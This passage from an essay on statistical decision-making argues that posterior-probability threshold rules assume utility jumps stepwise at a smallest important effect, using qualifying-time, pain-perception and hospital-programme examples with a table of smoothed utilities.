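A 95% threshold then corresponds to a loss about 9 times the gain instead of 19.

### Premise 5: value changes smoothly with effect size

The value of an effect sometimes does jump at a threshold. An athlete either meets the qualifying time for a championship or doesn't qualify, and a factory's emissions are either within the legal limit or above it. A reduction in pain may be worthless to a patient who can't feel the difference.

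However, when the value of an outcome jumps at a threshold, utility is usually still a smooth function of the effect size, as it was when patients needed a certain mobility score to live at home. If a runner is typically half a second too slow to qualify, and race times vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, saving 0.4 seconds gives a 43% chance of qualifying and saving 0.6 seconds gives a 57% chance.

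Differences between people have the same effect. Hopkins cites 10 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale as the smallest change in pain that people can perceive. If patients' limits vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 4, 40% would notice a reduction of 9 millimetres and 60% would notice a reduction of 11. Changes too small for a patient to notice can also matter. If three treatments each reduce pain by 5 millimetres, each would be worthless to a typical patient on its own, but most patients would feel the combined reduction.

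Uncertainty about where a jump lies also turns a step into a smooth curve, as it did for the smallest important effect. If exceeding the limit is worth 1, the value of each effect size is the probability that the limit lies below it. The table uses an assumed normal distribution for the limit, with a mean of 0.20.

| True effect | Limit known exactly | Standard deviation 0.02 | Standard deviation 0.10 |
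|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Most people who call 0.20 the smallest important effect could not say that 0.18 is worthless and 0.22 is fully worthwhile, so the last column describes their values more accurately than the first. If there is a real chance that the limit is exactly 0.20, for instance because a contract may specify it, part of the jump in utility at 0.20 remains.

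Any jump that remains in the utility can be added to the continuous curve. Suppose a health service pays the hospital a bonus worth 0.10 per patient if the programme's average benefit is above 0.20, and will eventually measure that benefit almost exactly. The bonus adds 0.10 × P(θ > 0.20) to the expected utility. In the imprecise example, with a harm factor of 5 and a cost of 0.20, this raises the expected utility from −0.02 to 0.04, so the hospital should now adopt the programme. The calculation uses the exceedance probability together with the sizes of the benefits and harms.

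The argument therefore depends on whether value keeps changing on either side of the jump, not on whether the utility function is smooth. A threshold rule assumes that value is constant on each side, but someone can believe in a jump at 0.20 without making that assumption.

### What a defender of threshold rules must reject

Someone who uses a threshold on the posterior probability can accept the first four premises and has to reject only the fifth, because the threshold rule maximises expected utility when the utility function is a step function. Rejecting it is plausible when only a single known limit matters, as it might for an athlete who cares only about qualifying and whose results hardly vary. It is much less plausible for patients, who can be a little better or a great deal worse.

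Rejecting another premise doesn't lead directly to the usual thresholds either. A defender who rejects the fourth premise to protect patients has a reason to limit the probability of serious harm, which is different from requiring near-certainty of a benefit. For example, a hospital could refuse any programme with more than a 0.5% probability of an effect below −0.20, then maximise expected utility. The programme in the precise example has a 0.15% probability of such an effect and passes, while the one in the imprecise example has an 11% probability and fails. The hospital would then adopt the programme in the precise example, even though it fails a rule requiring a 95% probability of an effect above 0.20.

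Without the second premise, there is no posterior probability to put a threshold on. The defender could use minimax regret, but it leads to the conventional significance cut-off only when a follow-up study is extremely cheap. Someone who rejects the first premise can keep a threshold as a way of describing evidence, but would then need another method for choosing a treatment.

The most practical defence of a fixed threshold concerns the third premise. A regulator and a company may be able to agree on a threshold even if they can't agree on a utility curve. They would still have to choose its level, and a level that makes sense for a mild side effect may be far too low for a fatal one.
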